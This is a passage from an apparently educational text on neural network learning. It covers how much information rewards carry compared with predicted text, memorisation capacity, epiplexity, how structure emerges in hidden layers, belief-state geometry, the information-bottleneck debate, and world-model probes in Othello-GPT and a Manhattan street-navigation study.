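But the hidden unit's activity is now positive, so the ordinary rule raises the output weight to −0.19 after the second step and 0.49 after the third. By then the output is 0.85. The output weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback changes the hidden weight in the right direction.

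This makes exact gradients look less essential for getting information to the hidden layers. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, departed further from backpropagation by sending the output error directly to each hidden layer through that layer's own random connections. Even very deep networks trained this way could fit their training data perfectly. All these methods still send the hidden layers an error computed from the targets, and the network whose hidden layers received no error signal barely improved.

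These results may not generalise far. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analysed two-layer networks with squared error and found that the weights align with the random feedback only when training includes regularization, usually a penalty on large weights. The experiments also used networks tiny by current standards. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who spent a long time on biologically plausible substitutes for backpropagation, reports that they work at small scale and fail badly at large scale. It suggests, in a footnote without data, that most of them slightly distort the objective and that large networks can't tolerate the distortion.

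### Labels, tokens and rewards

A label, a page of text and a reward can all train the same network, but they supply very different numbers of bits.

| Feedback | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The dry day in the rain example | 1.89 bits |
| A pass/fail reward, when the model passes half the time | 1 bit on average |
| A pass/fail reward, when the model passes 1% of the time | 0.08 bits on average |
| 1,000 tokens at 2 bits each | 2,000 bits |

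The dry day exceeds 1 bit because the network gave rain the higher probability. The reward figures are averages that assume the pass rate is already known. At a 1% pass rate, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but each of the far more common failures carries only about 0.01 bits. If the model never passes, the reward carries no information. On average, a pass/fail reward at the end of a 1,000-token attempt supplies at most about a two-thousandth as many bits as predicting 1,000 tokens of someone else's text.

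Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) turns this comparison into an argument about how much a model can learn from rewards. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, and training makes that answer more likely if the reward was better than average and less likely if it was worse. The update is

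G = S × Adv

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer, and the advantage, Adv, is the reward minus the average reward for other attempts at the same problem.

S may have billions of entries, but they depend only on the model's weights and its answer, so they can all be computed before the answer is marked. Marking determines only the advantage, a single number that multiplies every entry of S. So, given the model's history, the update can't carry more information about the reward rule than the advantage does. If the advantage has two possible values, that is at most 1 bit, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the model.

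Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested a consequence of this using LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives about 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt. The smallest adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, which should be ample, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, where every token supplies information, small adapters fell behind after a while, and the smallest fell behind soonest.

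The argument predicts this contrast. But the experiment did not measure how many bits the adapter had absorbed, and a tiny adapter could also be enough if the original model was already close to solving the problems. Thinking Machines Lab describes its figure as an upper bound, not a general law of reinforcement learning. An agent that also learns to predict what it will observe could get much more information from each attempt.

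DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts during that training. At most 1 bit per attempt gives a total of only about 660 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long novel as plain text. If this bound holds, most of such a model's information about the world must have come from its earlier training to predict text.

### Which bits matter?

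*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* disputes the conclusion that training with rewards must be inefficient. It points out that such training can produce large gains within ten steps, which prediction hardly ever does. According to the essay, training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token works less well than the policy gradient. This seems even harder to reconcile with the bit count, since predicting every token supplies far more bits than marking each answer as a pass.

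Its explanation is that a reward bit is entirely about the task, while most of the bits in a successful answer are irrelevant to whether it passes, such as those that record which of two equivalent phrases the model used. Similarly, a driver who knows the town needs only one bit to choose the right turn at a fork, and the thousands of bits in a page of the phone book would not help.

The essay accepts the counting argument for learning from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games from points alone needed enormous amounts of play, and rewards could never supply enough bits to teach a language. Rewards work on language models because the models have already learned most of what they need from prediction, so only a small change remains. The essay calls itself speculative and contains no experiments, but its distinction between the number of bits and their relevance doesn't depend on any.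 The bound on policy gradients limits only the amount of information, so it doesn't conflict with that distinction.

### Surprise that never becomes knowledge

Surprise also overstates how much a network learns from prediction, since even a perfect model of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit at every toss. Backpropagation still sends signals, because the output error is −0.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails. These errors average out to zero over many tosses, but the signal from any one toss is as large as it would be for an error the network could correct.

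A network can also learn the noise. If it trains repeatedly on the same 100 tosses, and something in the input identifies each toss, it can memorise the results and reduce its surprise to zero. Its weights then store those 100 bits, which are useless for predicting toss 101.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data of this kind to measure how much a network can store, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of entropy, so each sequence has 704 bits. Since the sequences have no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. The number of bits by which its surprise falls below the chance level is therefore the number of bits it has stored.

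As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store information in the weights.

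Other measurements give different numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for networks trained on random labels. The number of bits per weight seems to depend on the network and what it has to remember, but total storage still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

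Whichever figure is right, it is small compared with the training data of a large language model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss of a language model at around 1 bit per token, so the total loss over the text would be about 500 times the number of bits the weights could store. The storage estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but even a tenfold error would leave a wide gap.

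*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a rougher estimate that makes the two look well matched. It assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and was trained on about ten trillion tokens, and estimates a capacity of 3 bits per token. That works out to about 30 bits per weight, close to the raw size of a 32-bit number. At the measured 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity would be about 0.36 bits per token.

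Limited storage favours general patterns because a network can store a pattern once and use it many times. Suppose knowing that "u" usually follows "q" saves 4 bits whenever a "q" appears. In a text with a million q's, this rule saves 4 million bits and takes little space to store. Memorising a particular sentence helps only when that sentence appears.

Morris and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they replaced the random tokens with web text. Models trained on little text memorised it. Once the text contained more information than the models could store, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones. With enough text, they completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so memorisation no longer explained their correct completions. The researchers suggest that a full network has to share information between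 examples, but their experiment did not measure the cause of the shift.

A model can also learn general properties of random data without measurably memorising any examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, starting from models that had already learned from ordinary text. One such model assigned too much probability to text-like patterns, so it needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits of information. Training reduced this to about 840 bits even for sequences the adapter had never seen, so the adapter had learned something general about random tokens. With the largest dataset, however, no training sequence took fewer than 704 bits to encode, so the measured memorisation was zero.

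### What a limited learner can extract

Separating structure from noise takes a definition of structure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, base theirs on the shortest way to transmit a dataset. The sender first transmits a program that gives each possible dataset a probability, then the data, encoded with the help of that program. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own length. Finzi and colleagues also require the program to run within a time limit T. Of all the programs that do, they take the one that minimises

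length of program + average surprise at the data

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "every result is equally likely" is a very short program. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when a long program reduces the remaining surprise by more than the length it adds.

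One way to estimate epiplexity uses the loss during training. Suppose a model trains on five batches of a million tokens each, and its average loss on each batch, measured before training on it, is 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token. The total is 17 million bits. If the final model's loss is still 2 bits per token, 10 million of those bits remain unpredictable to it. The other 7 million are an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed. For fair coin flips, this estimate is zero because the loss never falls.

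Finzi and colleagues consider this estimate crude. A stricter method, which counts the bits needed for one model to train another, usually gives figures several times smaller. The two methods still tend to rank datasets in the same order.

The time limit matters because something can be simple and still look random. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long string of digits. With unlimited time, a learner could find the seed by trying every possibility, so in principle the string contains only as much information as the seed. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no learner with realistic computing power can predict the digits. For such a learner, the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

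Finzi and colleagues showed a similar effect using rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours'. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the result. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, the loss stayed high and the models learned almost nothing. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training and the models learned a great deal.

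More computation can reduce what a model needs to learn. In another experiment with rule 54, one kind of model had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model became the better choice, and the estimated program length fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably found the simple rule, while the direct model was accumulating shortcuts, such as how small patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide. They inferred this from the models' losses and did not examine the models' internal states.

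The order of the data matters too. The researchers wrote out a large collection of chess games in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. Under classical information theory, both versions contain the same total information. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the final position requires inferring how the game got there. Given enough computation, models trained on the harder order had a higher loss but learned more structure.

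After further training on new tasks, those models did equally well at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a network has learned more. Epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is relevant to a later task, so it doesn't measure usefulness either.

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small photographs. In all three, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs the least, even though the photographs contained the most information overall. More than 99% of the photographs' information was unpredictable to the models, including exact pixel values.

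## Why does reducing error produce structured internal states?

A network with limited storage does better if it stores general patterns instead of individual examples. That doesn't explain how gradient descent finds the patterns, since each update depends only on the current errors and the objective has no term for what the hidden layers should contain. In a few small networks, researchers can watch the structure form and work out where it comes from.

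### The family trees

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact about the trees is a triple, such as "Colin, aunt, Jennifer". The network receives the first person and the relationship, and has to produce the second person.

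The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, with one active unit in each group. The people units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both sets of six feed a middle layer of 12 units. That layer feeds six more units, which feed 24 output units, one per person. When the input is "Colin" and "aunt", two output units should be active, because Colin has two aunts.

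The inputs contain nothing about age or ancestry. Colin's input unit has no more in common with his sister Charlotte's than with an Italian grandfather's. Yet after training, the first of the six hidden units for people mainly separated the English from the Italians. The second coded a person's generation, and the sixth coded their branch of the family. Most units other than the first ignored nationality, so each English person produced much the same hidden activity as their Italian counterpart.

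The structure seems to come from the training signals. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts. When either appears with "father", the target is James, so backpropagation pushes both hidden states towards whatever activates James's output unit. Over many examples, people with similar answers end up with similar states. A person's generation also helps answer almost any question, because a father is always one generation up and a nephew one generation down. With only six units for 24 people, there are too few for each person to have their own, which favours features that help with many people at once.

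The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 triples, and it answered the other four correctly. An annotated edition of Hinton's *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, also from 1986, explains why this is harder than it looks. If "Colin, father, James" is one of the missing triples, Colin's input unit has been active in training with other people's output units but never with James's. A method that only counted which inputs and outputs occur together would therefore be biased against the right answer.

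The test had only four questions, and the researchers identified what the units coded by inspecting their weights, without intervening on them. But they shrank every weight by 0.2% after each of the 1,500 updates. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error would have lost about 95% of its starting size, so the large weights that remained probably helped reduce it.

Another network in the same paper is small enough to check completely. It has six inputs, each on or off, and was trained to detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. No single input provides any evidence about this. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, each of the two hidden units had equal and opposite weights for mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. Only symmetrical patterns could cancel, because the weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, and no combination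 of 1, 2 and 4, added or subtracted, makes zero. Gradient descent produced these weights from random starting values and a list of right answers.

### Why animals and plants separate first

These examples show that structure can emerge, but not when or in what order. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) answered both questions exactly for deep linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. A single layer of weights could compute anything such a network can, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns.

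Their main example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, and each property has an output unit. All four share one property, which we can take to be growing. The animals can move and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The network learns from the correlations between items and properties. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes, each of which links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties. One mode gives the canary and salmon a weight of ½ each and the oak and rose −½ each. (The squares of the weights add up to 1, so that modes are comparable.) If we add up each property with these weights, moving gets 1, roots −1, flying and swimming ½ each, bark and petals −½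 each, and growing 0. The strength of the mode is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has weights of about 0.71 and −0.71. Only flying and swimming contribute to it, and its strength is 1. The animal/plant mode is stronger because it combines properties that several items share.

To see how strength affects learning, call a mode's strength in the data s. Let c be its current strength in the first layer of weights and d its strength in the second. The network then reproduces the mode with strength a = cd, which leaves an error of s − a. As in the rain example, each layer changes by the error multiplied by the other layer's strength. In suitable units of time:

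dc/dt = d(s − a)  and  dd/dt = c(s − a)

If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is tiny, it grows like money at compound interest, with an interest rate of 2s. As it approaches s, the growth stops. The time the network needs to learn a mode is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.0001, they develop like this:

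| Mode | Strength | Time to reach half strength | Then: canary flies | Then: salmon flies | Then: oak flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns shows the network's predictions once it has fully learned that column's mode and the stronger ones. At first it treats all four items alike, and since one in four flies, it predicts 0.25 for each. Then it separates animals from plants and predicts 0.5 for each animal. For a while, the network increasingly predicts that salmon fly, although no example showed a flying salmon. The total error falls throughout, because the animal/plant mode improves more predictions than it worsens. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's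 mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

The hidden states go through the same stages. An item's position along each mode's axis in the hidden layer is √a times its weight in the mode, so items have nearly the same state until the network learns the modes that distinguish them. This affects how the network generalises. Suppose someone teaches it a new property of the canary by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. Just after the animal/plant split, the network extends the property to the salmon at full strength and to the oak at 0.21. Once it has learned all the modes, the strengths are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow with age.

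Depth causes the network to learn the modes in order. In a network with one layer of weights, da/dt = s − a, so every mode starting from zero reaches half its strength at the same time, t = 0.69, and the network never predicts that a salmon can fly.

The order also depends on the data. The network learns stronger distinctions first, and in many datasets these are the broader ones. For features that pass down a family tree of species with occasional mutations, the analysis shows that broader distinctions are always stronger. But in other datasets, if the groups within a broad category are sufficiently unlike each other, a narrower distinction can be stronger, and the network learns it first.

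Some patterns are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K₀ items that tend to share K_f features, hidden in a large table of N₀ items and N_f features. Features occur with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. In large tables, the network can recover the category only if

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K₀K_f/√(N₀N_f) > 1

In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the left side is about 1.26 for a category of 40 items and 40 features. For 30 items and 30 features it is 0.71, which is too low for the category to be distinguished from the noise. A category can therefore exist in the data without affecting what the hidden layer learns.

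### Beyond straight lines

The linear theory can't explain the family-tree network. A linear network adds the effect of the person to the effect of the relationship, so changing "uncle" to "aunt" would alter the output in the same way for everyone. But the correct change depends on the person, because Colin and his Italian counterpart have different aunts. Saxe and colleagues say their model covers only a small part of human semantic knowledge and leaves out context, causal reasoning and the roles people play in events. The exact solution also assumes slow learning, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs.

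Evidence suggests that nonlinear networks learn in the same order. Rogers and McClelland had earlier simulated a nonlinear network that also separated animals from plants, then birds from fish, and the linear theory was developed to explain this result. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) notes that both kinds of network also go through long periods with little improvement, followed by sudden drops in error. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), concludes that deep linear networks capture much of this development qualitatively.

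*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks, whose units output zero unless their weighted sum is positive. Once we know which units are on for a given input, the rest of the calculation is linear, so we can analyse the network as a set of linear modules. But different inputs turn on different units, and training changes which ones. A theory built from linear modules can therefore use the equations above, but must also account for which modules are active.

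### Keeping track of a hidden state

The canary's properties never change, but the right prediction for the next word or event often depends on something that changes and that the network can't observe. For example, suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in this cycle.

After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer can be certain that the random digit is next, because if the 0 had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed it. After seeing 1 and then 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to print its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either pair. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 0 and then 1, and is 1 with probability ¾ if the observer saw 1 and then 0. An observer who kept only the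 prediction for the next digit would lose the information needed to predict the one after it.

The best possible predictor of a process with hidden states tracks a probability for each of those states. Researchers call this probability distribution a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, develop internal states that match these distributions.

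Their main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C, which are the transformer's only input. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs the letter belonging to its new state with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

To update a belief state, the predictor takes each possible new state and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to get there while printing the observed letter. It then rescales the totals to add up to 1. Starting from ⅓ for each state:

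| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, then B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each letter moves the point by a fixed rule that maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy, and the next letter shrinks that copy again. Plotting the belief states for many sequences therefore produces a fractal, with copies nested inside copies. The probabilities of the process determine its exact shape, which makes the fractal an unusually specific prediction about the inside of a network.

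Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in sequences of up to ten letters. At each position, the transformer has a list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. The researchers looked for a linear function, in effect a linear probe, from those numbers to the correct belief state. After training, the function's output closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

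A flexible enough probe might produce a fractal from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe's outputs all fell near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's loss fell.

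In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A, and the same goes for the other letters. This makes Mess3 an easy case in one respect, because simple arithmetic can recover the belief state from correct next-letter predictions. A network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore contain that information in some form, although nothing guarantees that a linear probe can read it.

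A second process provides a harder test. It prints two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The probe failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when the researchers joined the numbers from all the layers. Distances between the transformer's states, as read by the probe, closely followed distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but followed distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31).

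The transformer had evidently retained distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Training rewards this because those distinctions affect later predictions, whose errors also count towards the objective. But joining the layers gives the probe several times as many numbers to work with, so finding the pattern in the joined layers is a weaker test than finding it in one layer.

The theoretical argument is also less complete for transformers than for networks that read one symbol at a time and keep only a running summary. That summary must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, or later predictions suffer. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so it could in principle recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is less obvious, and treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. They also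 cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solved the second process perfectly without a linear layout of the belief states, so good prediction alone doesn't require that layout.

All of this evidence comes from probes. The researchers did not change the transformer's states to see whether its predictions changed accordingly, and they did not find the circuit that performs the updates. The processes they studied had at most five hidden states. Any process that generates ordinary text would have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could at best keep a compressed version of the belief state.

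There is also a question about which hidden states the network tracks, because infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same sequences, just as a spinner or a weighted coin could produce the same bet. Shai and colleagues expect training to lead to the smallest such mechanism, in a precise mathematical sense. (Whether networks recover the process behind richer data, such as board games and maps, is a separate matter.)

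### Does training squeeze out what is irrelevant?

The information bottleneck theory offers a more general explanation. On this view, a good hidden layer keeps the information about the input that helps predict the target and discards the rest. If X is the input, Y the target and T the hidden state, the ideal layer minimises

I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

where I is correlational information in bits and β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Suppose the input is two fair coins and the target is the result of the first. A layer that copies both coins has 2 bits about the input and 1 about the target. A layer that copies only the first has 1 bit about each, so it does the same job with less.

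Naftali Tishby and two collaborators described the information bottleneck in purely theoretical terms, and he later argued that deep networks learn this way. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported on a talk in which he presented evidence for this claim. In experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, the hidden layers of a small network first gained information about both the input and the target, then lost information about the input. They proposed that this second phase, compression, explains why networks generalise well and results from the randomness of training on a few examples at a time.

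In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argue that none of these claims holds in general. They first repeated the original experiment with the original code and found the same compression. When they replaced the units with ReLU units, the layers' information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. The result was similar for larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

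The original units used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1, and the researchers measured information by sorting each unit's activity into 30 equal bins between those limits. If one such unit has a weight of 1 and a single input drawn from a bell curve, its activity spreads almost evenly over the bins, which gives about 4.9 bits. As the weight grows, more inputs push the unit close to −1 or 1, until nearly all of its activity falls into the two end bins and the measured information drops towards 1 bit.

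But tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the unit's exact activity still identifies the input. Without bins or noise, its activity carries infinite information about a continuous input, both before and after the supposed compression. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so large weights don't crowd them into two bins.

Tishby's side could reply that binning is crude and that a better method might reveal compression in ReLU networks too. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and got similar results. In deep linear networks, they calculated the information exactly for a fixed amount of assumed noise, and again found no compression. But even a perfect estimator would require someone to assume bins or noise that the network doesn't have. This also limits Saxe and colleagues' own finding of no compression, which depends on the same kind of assumption.

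The other two claims can be tested more directly. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting (doing worse on new examples than on their training data), so compression can't be what makes networks generalise in all cases. Tanh networks also still compressed when the researchers removed the randomness from the updates by computing each one from the whole dataset.

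There is still evidence that networks can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, only 30 of which were relevant to the target. During training, the hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones grew. Its total information about the inputs didn't fall, and the loss and the gain happened at the same time rather than in separate phases.

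The information bottleneck theory is a weak explanation of how ordinary networks learn, but the principle is more clearly useful in networks that contain real noise or store activity at low precision. The hidden layers of these networks carry a finite amount of information, so engineers can make them compress it by adding a term to the objective that penalises irrelevant bits.

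## Do networks trained to predict recover the process behind their data?

The process that generated A, B and C had three hidden states, and the transformer trained on its output learned internal states arranged like the probabilities of those three. Researchers have also trained networks on sequences from much richer sources (board games, street networks and planetary orbits) and measured how much of the underlying process the networks recovered.

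### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so finding its colour from a list of moves generally means replaying the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. It had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network was given no information about which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

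On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on tournament games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers then removed a quarter of the possible games from the random data by excluding one of the four opening moves. A network trained on the rest had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its success.

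They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. For the network trained on random games, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one.

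To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its internal state by gradient descent, leaving the weights fixed, until the probe's output changed for one chosen square. They had to repeat the edit from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers still had access to the original moves and could restore the original board.

If the edited board had ten legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the mismatches. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if it had kept its original predictions. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Those boards never occur in training, so the network couldn't have retrieved the answers from memorized positions.

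### Mine and yours

The nonlinear probes left some doubt, because a flexible probe might compute the board itself from information about the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues later answered this doubt by relabelling the discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and showing that linear probes could then read the board. Editing the network's internal state along the corresponding directions also changed its moves as expected. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

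The labels matter because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. Suppose one of those numbers is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A 1 then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that indicates whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that, so it fails even though the internal state contains the information needed.

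The relative code also suits the task, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. A network that codes discs this way can use one rule for both players.

Even 99% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a hypothetical board on which discs never flip. Its linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. These figures imply that the no-flips board already matches the real one on roughly 80% of squares or more, so raw accuracy overstates the result. But the 92% is evidence that the network also tracks the flips, which are harder to predict.

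The finding doesn't seem to depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that different models had learned similar features. Because squares and colours are distinct concepts in the game, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that separate probes for each square would miss.

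### A city learned from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network could learn the streets of Manhattan from directions. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset used the shortest routes, another the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third random walks.

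The networks did very well on the usual measures. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

But a network can predict legal moves without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Differences between positions affect which moves are legal only much later, when columns fill up.

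Their own tests therefore look at longer continuations. They rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that in the smallest finite-state machine describing a process, for any two states, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not from the other. In the case of a city, a compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same corner. A distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes to different corners.

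| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections found by probe | Compression score | Differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

(The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect.)

The compression test is strict because it samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair on a single disagreement. If continuations average 50 turns and a network misjudges one turn in 2,000 at random, the network will fail about half the pairs. A network with a good map could therefore score 50% because of occasional random errors.

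The researchers tested whether the network's errors were just random by reconstructing a map from the routes generated by the network trained on random walks. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

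When the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the turns with other legal turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed a valid route only 8% of the time, down from 99% without detours. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns.

The contrast suggests how a network can have low prediction error and still have a bad map. The objective averages error over the training routes, and a shortest route never includes a wrong turn. If the network gives nonsense for a driver who has gone the wrong way, the mistake doesn't raise the training loss. Many different maps can therefore have almost the same loss on the training routes.

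For the same reason, a network can fail these tests and still predict well. With simulated traffic, the streets a driver has avoided are evidence about where the traffic is. A perfect predictor might treat two routes to the same corner differently because they suggest different traffic. Under the compression test, that would count as a mistake about the street map.

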